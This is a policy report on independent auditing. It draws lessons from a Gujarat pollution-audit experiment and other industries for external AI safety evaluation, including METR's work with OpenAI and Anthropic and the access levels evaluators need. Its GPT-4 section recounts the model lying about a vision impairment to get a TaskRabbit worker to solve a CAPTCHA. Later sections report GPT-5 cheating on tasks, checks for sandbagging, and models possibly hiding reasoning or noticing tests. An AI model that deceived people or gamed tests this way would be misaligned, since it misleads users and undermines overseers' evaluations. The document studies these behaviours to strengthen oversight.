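Duflo's team worked with the board on an experiment covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. It included all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this type of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The flat rate was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The plant could no longer dismiss an auditor or bargain over the fee, and the auditor could not demand more money from a plant that feared a bad report.

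Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen, but the visits were unannounced. In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for inaccuracy, although auditors may have expected to lose work if their readings were consistently wrong.

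In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the auditor's reading minus the back-check reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely readings vary. This put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged the scores for six water pollutants and separately for three air pollutants, then combined the two:

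Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score 0, and one whose readings were on average 0.4 standard deviations too low for water and 0.2 too low for air would score −0.3. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average payment stayed at 45,000.

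Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare audits with independent readings in both groups. The researchers didn't warn the auditors, use the results to set their pay or give the results to the board. About six months after the last audit visits, they surveyed pollution in all the plants they could reach and collected 2,953 samples from 408 of them.

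### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old rules, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks. The back-checks showed that 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, perhaps because a plant that passed by a wide margin would have looked suspicious.

The new rules made auditors report much more honestly. Their readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the back-checks, closing 50% to 70% of the original gap. They were also 23 percentage points (about 80%) less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

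Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared each firm's work under one set of rules with its own work under the other. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Extra profit doesn't seem to explain it either, at least on average. The researchers estimated that proper measurement added 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

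Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new rules, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. To isolate the effect of the audits, the researchers left out plants that also received extra inspections in a separate experiment.

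These results are more convincing than the survey evidence because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules. Some plants in both groups filed no audit, which could have distorted the comparison of reports, but the filing rates were similar and the researchers tried several adjustments. Plants in both groups also knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day. The researchers thought plants under the new rules were more likely to do this, which would have made the improvement in reporting look smaller than it was.

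Economists had argued since the 1980s that repeated dealings can keep people honest, but in Gujarat the prospect of future business rewarded auditors for keeping an unspoken promise to the plants and misleading the regulator. A reputation for leniency brought in more work, and the regulator, to which the auditors had a formal duty, rarely checked.

### Why the parts of the treatment cannot be separated

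The plants in the treatment group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks as one package, with accuracy pay added in the second year. No group had back-checks but chose its own auditors, for instance. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. There was some evidence that accuracy pay helped further, but not from a randomized comparison.

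They also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee but not back-checked could take the fee and a bribe as well. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would do little to change an auditor that wanted to be rehired, since plants would still prefer a lenient one. And a randomly assigned auditor with too small a fee might continue to invent readings because it couldn't afford to take them. If this reasoning is correct, it may not make sense to ask which part did the most, because each part's effect depends on the others.

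Duflo's team cites other research consistent with these findings. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Another study compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Both studies concern commercial incentives, but some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results suggest that changing incentives can still help a great deal.

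### How other industries check on companies

IT outsourcing is a useful comparison because a client has some of the same difficulties with a vendor as the public has with AI developers. The vendor knows much more about its own security than the client does. Chen and Anwar (2026), in *Fortress and Gatekeeper*, point out that a certificate describes a vendor's controls at one moment, that clients seldom use their contractual right to audit, and that vendors fill in their own security questionnaires.

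In November 2025 an attacker stole data about some OpenAI users from Mixpanel, an analytics company that had OpenAI as a client. The data included names and email addresses but no chats or passwords. Mixpanel learned of the theft on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and tightened its security requirements for other vendors. Clients can often punish a vendor this way, but the public has no similar way to dismiss an AI developer, or an evaluator that missed a problem.

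Contract research organisations run drug trials for pharmaceutical companies. The drug company, which has an interest in the result, chooses and pays the research organisation and usually owns the data. But the law limits the company's control. Regulators, not the contracting parties, decide what evidence is good enough to approve a drug, and they can inspect the trial and refuse to rely on its data. The United States also requires companies to post the results of many trials on a public register, whether or not a journal publishes them.

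Research suppliers may also look for ways around their clients' controls. Kohtamäki and Ylimäki compared seven cases to see how research and development suppliers manoeuvre when customers manage them through both contracts and relationships. Evaluators might do this too, for example by agreeing to a developer's preferred tests in order to get time for their own.

In a financial audit, the company being audited pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States made auditors of public companies answer to an independent overseer, which decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. Three former heads of the country's securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that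 had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Resident bank examiners are the closest match to evaluators who work inside an AI developer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal regulator, keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks. They read internal documents, question staff and follow the bank's affairs over long periods. The regulator chooses the examiners and sets the fees that banks pay towards its costs, and a bank can't refuse the examiners entry. Federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they recently oversaw until a year after they leave the agency, so that they are less tempted by the prospect of a job there.

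Access of this kind doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what examiners find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examination findings are confidential, so depositors did not know about the supervisors' concerns. Bank examination is less open in this respect than AI evaluation, where at least some evaluators publish reports.

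| | IT outsourcing | Contract research | Financial audit | Resident bank examination | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The client | The drug company | The audited company | Banks, through fees the regulator sets | The developer, a donor or a government, depending on the evaluator |
| **Who selects** | The client | The drug company | The company, usually through a committee of its board | The regulator | Usually the developer |
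| **Who benefits** | The client and its customers | The drug company and future patients | Investors and lenders | Depositors and the wider economy | The public, and the developer if the findings are good |
| **Who holds the knowledge** | The vendor | The research organisation knows the trial; the drug company knows the drug | The company's managers | The bank, but examiners can demand records | The developer |
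| **Who controls publication** | The client and vendor, apart from legal duties to report data breaches | The drug company, apart from results it must post by law | The law, which requires public companies to publish the auditor's opinion | The regulator, which keeps most findings secret | Often the developer, through approval or redaction rights |
| **What happens after a breach** | The client can sue or leave | The client can sue; regulators can reject the data | The overseer can fine or ban the auditor; investors may sue | The regulator can fine the bank or restrict its business | Usually a loss of trust or access; legal remedies are unclear |

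### Which findings apply to AI evaluation

Letting the subject of an inspection choose its inspector is likely to be a danger in AI too. Auditors in Gujarat wanted to be hired again for the fee, and even AI evaluators that take no fee want to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. But the Gujarat results are no reason to assume that 29% of AI evaluation findings are false, because nonprofit evaluators with public reputations may behave quite differently from small audit firms competing on price.

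Professional standards alone may do little to fix the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors, among other reforms. Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited their workloads and made them stop auditing a plant after three years, but many still filed false reports. Decertification was a weak threat while nobody was repeating the auditors' measurements.

Back-checks should work for automated AI tests. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests and compare the scores, but it would need access to the same checkpoint, because a newer version might behave differently. A judgement about whether a model is inclined to deceive its users would be much harder to back-check, because two competent evaluators could disagree without either having done poor work. Paying them according to how well they agreed might only teach them to give conventional answers.

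The fall in pollution is less likely to have an equivalent in AI. Factories expected the board, which had the power to close them, to penalise them if honest audits showed high readings. An AI developer facing no comparable penalty might read an accurate report and release the model anyway. Publishing the report could put some pressure on the developer, but only if customers, investors or officials cared about the findings.

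Random assignment would also have greater drawbacks in AI than it did in Gujarat. An auditor can collect a water sample without knowing the plant's engineers well, because the method is standard. An AI evaluator depends more on tacit knowledge, and would lose much of it if it had to switch developers for every release. The outsourcing studies support long relationships for similar reasons, although their evidence is weaker. But an evaluator can have a long relationship with a developer without the developer deciding whether it stays. A resident bank examiner, for example, may spend years getting to know a bank, but the bank can't replace the examiner with a more lenient one.

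## 2022 to 2025: from informal access to written agreements with approval rights

The first outsiders to test frontier AI models did so by invitation and under a duty of secrecy, without the statutory right to see documents that a bank examiner has. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and kept testing and adjusting it until its release in March 2023. The groups it invited to help included ARC Evals, a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team, which is now METR.

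### Testing GPT-4 by invitation

ARC Evals tested for "autonomous replication", in which a model keeps itself running on a rented server without human help, obtains money and computing power, and uses them to make more copies of itself. ARC Evals broke this down into fairly basic tasks, such as installing an open-source language model on a server. The model proposed one action at a time. If the action was safe and legal, the team let it go ahead and gave the model the result. If the model tried to send an email, a researcher received it and replied as the recipient might have.

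The team had early versions of GPT-4, but OpenAI didn't let it fine-tune them, that is, train them further on examples of a particular task. This was a serious gap because developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model may also claim that it can't do something when it can. Fine-tuning is one of the best ways to find out what such a model can do.

The researchers made up for this by hand. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a magazine interview from June 2023, Barnes described asking the model for several possible actions and letting a person choose the most promising. Sometimes the researchers corrected facts it had made up, to see whether it would then succeed or whether its reasoning had a deeper fault. They had no good way to connect it to the web, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where it directed. In one test, GPT-4 used a worker from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd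 jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

These methods gave the model extra help, as intended, but they couldn't show how much fine-tuning would have added. OpenAI then released a version that ARC Evals had never tested. It could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. When it launched the model, the company wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

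METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, posted by the end of May 2024, that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The projects were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. METR's website said at the time that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, and that METR did not yet have any.

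ARC Evals had argued on its first website that if an AI might cause a global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it couldn't be left to the developer alone. But OpenAI alone made that decision for GPT-4. If the team had found something alarming, it could have tried to persuade OpenAI in private but couldn't have told the public. It accepted these terms largely because it was still learning how to evaluate a model. It called its methods early-stage and experimental, and said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

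### The complaint of May 2024

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent organisation, and it became METR that December. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Many people who followed AI safety had assumed that METR routinely saw new models. Stein-Perlman, who ran a blog tracking AI developers' safety practices, could find only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator. Google DeepMind had given the British institute what he considered minimal access.

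Stein-Perlman deliberately excluded red-teaming, in which a developer asks several experts to spend perhaps ten hours each trying to make a model misbehave, whereas an external evaluator might bring tests that took 10,000 hours to develop. Google had invited outside groups to examine Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks in early 2024, paid them for their time and let them switch off its safety filters. Stein-Perlman overlooked this at first and added it after a reader corrected him.

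METR's publications are consistent with his complaint. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation report between March 2023 and August 2024, though METR may have done some work in that period without publishing a report.

It was also unclear to outsiders what the developers had agreed to, if anything. After the British government held an international AI summit in November 2023, officials and journalists reported that companies had agreed to let the UK institute test their models before release. Stein-Perlman suspected that these reports were mistaken, because the summit's statement on safety testing contained no specific commitment, and the companies had not cleared up the confusion.

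Developers seldom defended their position in public. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post had asked someone at a developer about using external evaluators, and was told that the evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out what its models could do. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed person's opinion, but the argument is plausible, because staff may work with a model for months and know which instructions and tools suit it.

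But the developers were partly responsible for that advantage. ARC Evals couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 because OpenAI hadn't allowed it to, and an evaluator that receives a model shortly before launch will seem slow however fast it works. The company also has a stake in the answer, even if it is more skilled. A developer could have shared its best techniques with the evaluator and let the evaluator check the results.

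A more practical objection was that outside testing took a lot of work. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant support from its scientists and engineers. Someone who appeared to have inside knowledge of the project attributed this to ordinary early problems. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR needed a model that stayed online, and both organisations kept changing their contacts. This person thought granting access was easy once the systems were in place, provided the developer trusted the evaluator not to leak information or damage the developer's reputation without good cause.

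The same person suggested a simple rule that would give METR access to any model that at least ten people at the developer could use. Developers would commit to the rule publicly and enforce it themselves. METR would have had a standing right to access instead of depending on invitations, and anyone who knew the facts could have told whether a company had followed the rule.

### The memorandums of August 2024

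Governments obtained clearer promises that summer. Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June, and the institute shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute (which became CAISI in 2025). In August, the US institute announced memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it described as the first of their kind.

FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The companies would also work with the institute on evaluating models and reducing risks, and the institute planned to join with the British in giving them feedback on safety. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but these two agreements went further by providing for government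 staff to examine particular models.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do. Whether a court would enforce it depends on its wording and on whether the parties meant to be bound, not on its title. Many memorandums state that they create no legal obligations, sometimes with an exception for confidentiality. An evaluator can therefore be legally bound to keep a model secret while the developer has no legal duty to provide it.

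Even if the announced promise had been an enforceable contract, it would have left the companies a lot of freedom. Someone would have had to decide which models were "major". A developer could have handed over an early checkpoint, or the final model the day before launch, and still have given access "prior to" release. The institute also had no power to stop a launch, whatever it found. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and voluntary standards but doesn't license AI products.

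The memorandums made public both the promise and who had made it. If OpenAI had released a major model without showing it to the institute, journalists could have asked why, and the company would have had to explain. Informal promises depend on this kind of penalty. The arrangement also outlasted a change of president. Under its new name, the institute tested the cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

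### Secrecy and approval in return for access

Private evaluators also gained more regular access. METR lists nine reports produced in partnership with a developer between August 2024 and November 2025, after almost a year and a half with none. Not all of them informed a release, since METR published its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months after the model came out. But by 2025 the terms had become fairly standard. The evaluator received an unreleased model and some private information about it, signed a non-disclosure agreement and let the developer review its report before publication.

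Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 refer to the evaluator as a "supplier" and classify the outputs of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. The supplier's own work product is also confidential if it comes from using such a model. An evaluator could therefore need OpenAI's permission to disclose the results of a test it had designed and run itself.

Under the excerpts, a model is non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the day the evaluator proposes to publish. For example, an evaluator might find in October that a checkpoint deceives users, and OpenAI might then release a corrected version in November. The evaluator can test the November version like any other customer, but its October results are still confidential because OpenAI never released that checkpoint. Readers might want to know about the October results too, since they would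 show what the training had produced and how much OpenAI had to correct.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 was among the most detailed under this arrangement. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI system searched GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR concluded that this was unlikely, although it caught the model cheating on many tasks. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" on matters that tests alone couldn't settle, such as how the company had trained the model. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

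Some of this material didn't reach the public. When asked about the redactions on an internet forum, METR's Lucas Sato said that METR had removed details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that it had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before launch. He said that none of these cuts, which readers could not check, had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

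METR set out the terms most precisely in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review was meant to protect confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on public access. But METR also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

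If the evaluation had gone badly, only the informal understanding would have kept OpenAI from using that right. The company had little reason to use it in this case, because METR judged the risk to be low. METR estimated that the model had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was in line with earlier progress.

Despite its warning to readers, METR supported the arrangement. It thought that developers should be able to share technical secrets with outsiders without having them published, and that both sides could experiment more easily without a formal oversight relationship. OpenAI's approval requirement still applied when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although the earlier pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no such requirement.

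### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The dated evaluation log in the same METR report shows how much an evaluator depended on the developer from day to day. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it gained access to the model's written reasoning, but without a guarantee that OpenAI would retain no data from the tests. It also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions that day. METR received a newer checkpoint on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November and told METR on 11 November that the newer checkpoint was the final one.

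On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results from that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR says its published results date from after the warning, except where it was clearly discussing the earlier checkpoint. The log contains no sign of bad faith, and OpenAI may well have warned METR as soon as it knew of the bug. But by then more than half of the time before the draft was due had passed, and the model launched on 19 November. A guaranteed testing period that restarts whenever the developer replaces or repairs the model would have protected METR against such delays.

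METR's conclusion also relied on OpenAI's answers to the checklist. The company stated, for instance, that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR published a summary of these statements and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them, so readers could see which parts of the assessment depended on OpenAI's word.

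### Reading Anthropic's unredacted report

In October 2025, METR tried a different kind of work with Anthropic by reviewing the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful action that a model takes on its own and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting a hidden weakness in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic released the report with METR's review and an internal one, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy.

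A small group at METR received a draft on 20 August, with Anthropic's proposed redactions marked and the text beneath them still readable. The group could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and could ask Apollo Research what it found when testing an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic also supplied the draft of its internal review, samples of data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a previous decision about the model's capabilities.

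Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as on the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges them by four criteria:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether its published reasons for doing so were convincing
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency
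- whether any of the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts fairly small. They covered Anthropic's data filtering, its training methods, the differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that the public version marked every cut where it occurred, and agreed that the missing details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

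Only one group of redactions affected METR's judgement of the claims. It included an estimate of how much more computation Opus 4 had used than an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these but recommended a public summary, and the final report told readers what kind of information METR had seen. Readers normally can't tell whether redacted passages undermine a document, but an evaluator who has read the passages can tell them without revealing the contents.

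METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To test them, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. This was a promising way to catch false or careless answers, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency.

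Written follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about bad behaviour may learn to leave it out of its reasoning and still behave just as badly. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A contract can require a developer to answer an evaluator's questions truthfully, but Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer, so the correction depended on METR knowing enough to ask again and on someone at Anthropic being willing to investigate.

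METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review had raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticisms. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue unwanted aims without revealing them in its reasoning. It cited unpublished answers in which Anthropic acknowledged a limited amount of training pressure to hide such reasoning. Anthropic had the right to review the text under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, but it made no changes, even to this passage.

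### A review and an independent assessment

METR distinguished this kind of review from an assessment in which an outsider builds its own case about how dangerous a model is. In the review, Anthropic decided which risks to consider, gathered most of the evidence and wrote the argument, while METR looked for flaws. A reviewer in this position may notice that a test is missing but can't know what it would have shown.

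METR did request more evidence, but it couldn't always check what it received. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computation, and it had to assume good faith for many other claims. It acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was closer to an independent assessment, since METR chose the risks, ran 170 of its own tasks and reached its own conclusion. But METR relied on OpenAI's statements about the training, and it dropped the question of whether a model could sabotage its developer, partly because a convincing answer might require much deeper cooperation with OpenAI. METR had more inside information when it reviewed Anthropic's safety argument, because it read unredacted documents and questioned the people who wrote them, but Anthropic chose the subject.

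### What developers offered in 2025

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared the outside testing of eight developers' models. Its information about access came mostly from the companies' own survey answers, with some from what they had published.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Publication by evaluators |
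|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Pre-release versions; depth not stated | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two weeks, at most three | A version without safety training or filters | Prior approval for pre-release tests; none needed for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, at most five | Black-box access with safety filters off | Not stated; Google's staff wrote the reports |
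| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | A version without safety training or filters | After company review, with possible redactions |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | A version without safety training or filters | No approval needed after release |

The institute found no mention of external testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Judged only by these terms, xAI and Z.ai did rather well. But xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders couldn't ask them whether they really had five weeks or what they found. Z.ai named one partner, a research academy that answers to a Chinese government ministry. Evaluators there may publish without the company's approval, but that doesn't show how free they are to criticise a Chinese company. OpenAI offered less time than xAI reported and kept a right of approval, but readers could learn more from its evaluators because it named nine outside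 groups and let METR publish a full report.

Google's external evaluators could choose their own methods. They then gave their analyses and raw data to Google's staff, who rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Google did not name the evaluators. Readers could not tell whether an evaluator agreed with Google's severity rating of its findings.

The comparison also shows that external tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had made the model widely available to its own staff, whereas xAI and Z.ai reported finishing tests of their models before that stage. Barnes had argued in 2023 that using a model inside a company could be almost as risky as releasing it publicly. If she was right, an evaluator that starts work a few weeks before public launch may be too late to warn of some of the dangers it is looking for.

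OpenAI's own account of its external testing is more favourable, but it contains evidence that outsiders influenced its work. OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted for its open-weight model gpt-oss and why it had rejected the others. METR published a summary of its own recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025, so readers could compare the two accounts. For GPT-5, OpenAI also asked a panel of biology experts to plan realistic projects with a version of the model that would answer even harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and OpenAI included the exercise in its published assessment.

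## 2024 to 2026: the access and the unwritten knowledge an evaluation needs

If GPT-5 had refused the biology experts' requests, the experts would have learned something about its safeguards but very little about its knowledge of biology. Each kind of missing access leads to different mistakes. A developer can supply most of what an evaluator lacks by changing a setting or sending a file, but some of it is knowledge that the developer's staff have never written down.

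### The errors that missing access causes

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that better access reduces both false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability, and false positives, in which they overestimate one. The paper draws on earlier research and discussions with experts, but doesn't estimate how many errors each kind of access would prevent.

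To measure what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version without refusal training and needs the developer to switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Otherwise the evaluator may mistake a refusal for inability. To test the safeguards, the evaluator needs them switched on, and it will find more weaknesses if it knows how they work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards for this purpose, along with details such as known vulnerabilities and classifier scores.

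A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem, can show why it gave a particular answer. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may have refused or held back. Good behaviour can also mislead. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have occurred because the model was aware it was being tested. An evaluator with only the final answers would see the same low rate and could easily be reassured.

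Developers make many versions of a model and usually choose which one outsiders see. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a frontier developer that tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best would still have scored about two standard deviations above the mean on average. In a safety test, the same selection could make a model look less dangerous than it is. An evaluator is better protected if it knows how many versions exist and can test more than one.

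Access to a model's internals can reveal behaviour too rare to find by asking. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, let the evaluator estimate the chance of a dangerous answer directly, at least for short answers. Fine-tuning, which OpenAI didn't let ARC Evals use on GPT-4, gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

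With white-box access, evaluators can also study and alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In research on open models, these methods have exposed dangerous capabilities that prompts missed. Charnock and colleagues thought that no external evaluator had yet tried them on a closed model. *Double Blind Evals* reports that some evaluators do receive weights for such tests, but that they tend to have deep relationships with the developer and may even be its employees. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but neither shows how much white-box access would change an outsider's findings on a frontier model.

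A developer's documents can help an evaluator interpret results and decide what to test. A model may fail a task because its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, forbids the attempt. An evaluator who hasn't read those instructions could record the failure as a lack of ability. Transcripts of the developer's own tests can show whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a poor test. Details of the training data suggest which kinds of dangerous knowledge to look for.

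Evaluators also need enough computing power, or enough free use of the developer's, to repeat their tests. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has about a one-in-eight chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts, that would almost never happen. A limit on how many requests an evaluator may send can therefore cause them to miss something the model can do.

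Most of this access is of little use without enough time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, build the software that a hard task requires or rerun tests that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that it never releases the version the evaluator tested.

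Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any developer had allowed more than 20 business days, although xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4.

### Grading access, assurance and risk

Charnock and colleagues sort these needs into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access. AL2 is "grey-box" access, which lets evaluators see or change some of the model's workings but not all. AL3 is white-box access, which includes gradients, a measure of how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

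| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries before release, checkpoints, reasoning traces, versions without refusal training, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, the classifiers' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines, direct access to the classifiers |
| **Information** | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | Tools and settings used in deployment, detailed methods of internal tests | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, data used for safety training |
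| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

They match the levels to three standards in the EU code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods) and think developers could offer AL2 today. But the evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too short to meet even AL1, the lowest level, which requires four working weeks. The levels are provisional because they are based on what companies have disclosed about their practices and on one reading of a loosely worded code.

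More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Log-probabilities let an evaluator learn more from fewer runs, which helps when the deadline is short. Long documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it. But some hidden faults are very hard to find without looking inside the model, however much its developer has explained.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-4, they examine the whole organisation and can rule out that it has deceived them about anything important. Current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and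 consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

Deep access to a model doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator might have full AL3 access and still have to take the developer's word that the model it tested was the one the developer's staff were using. Assurance can also expire. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, which might be within days.

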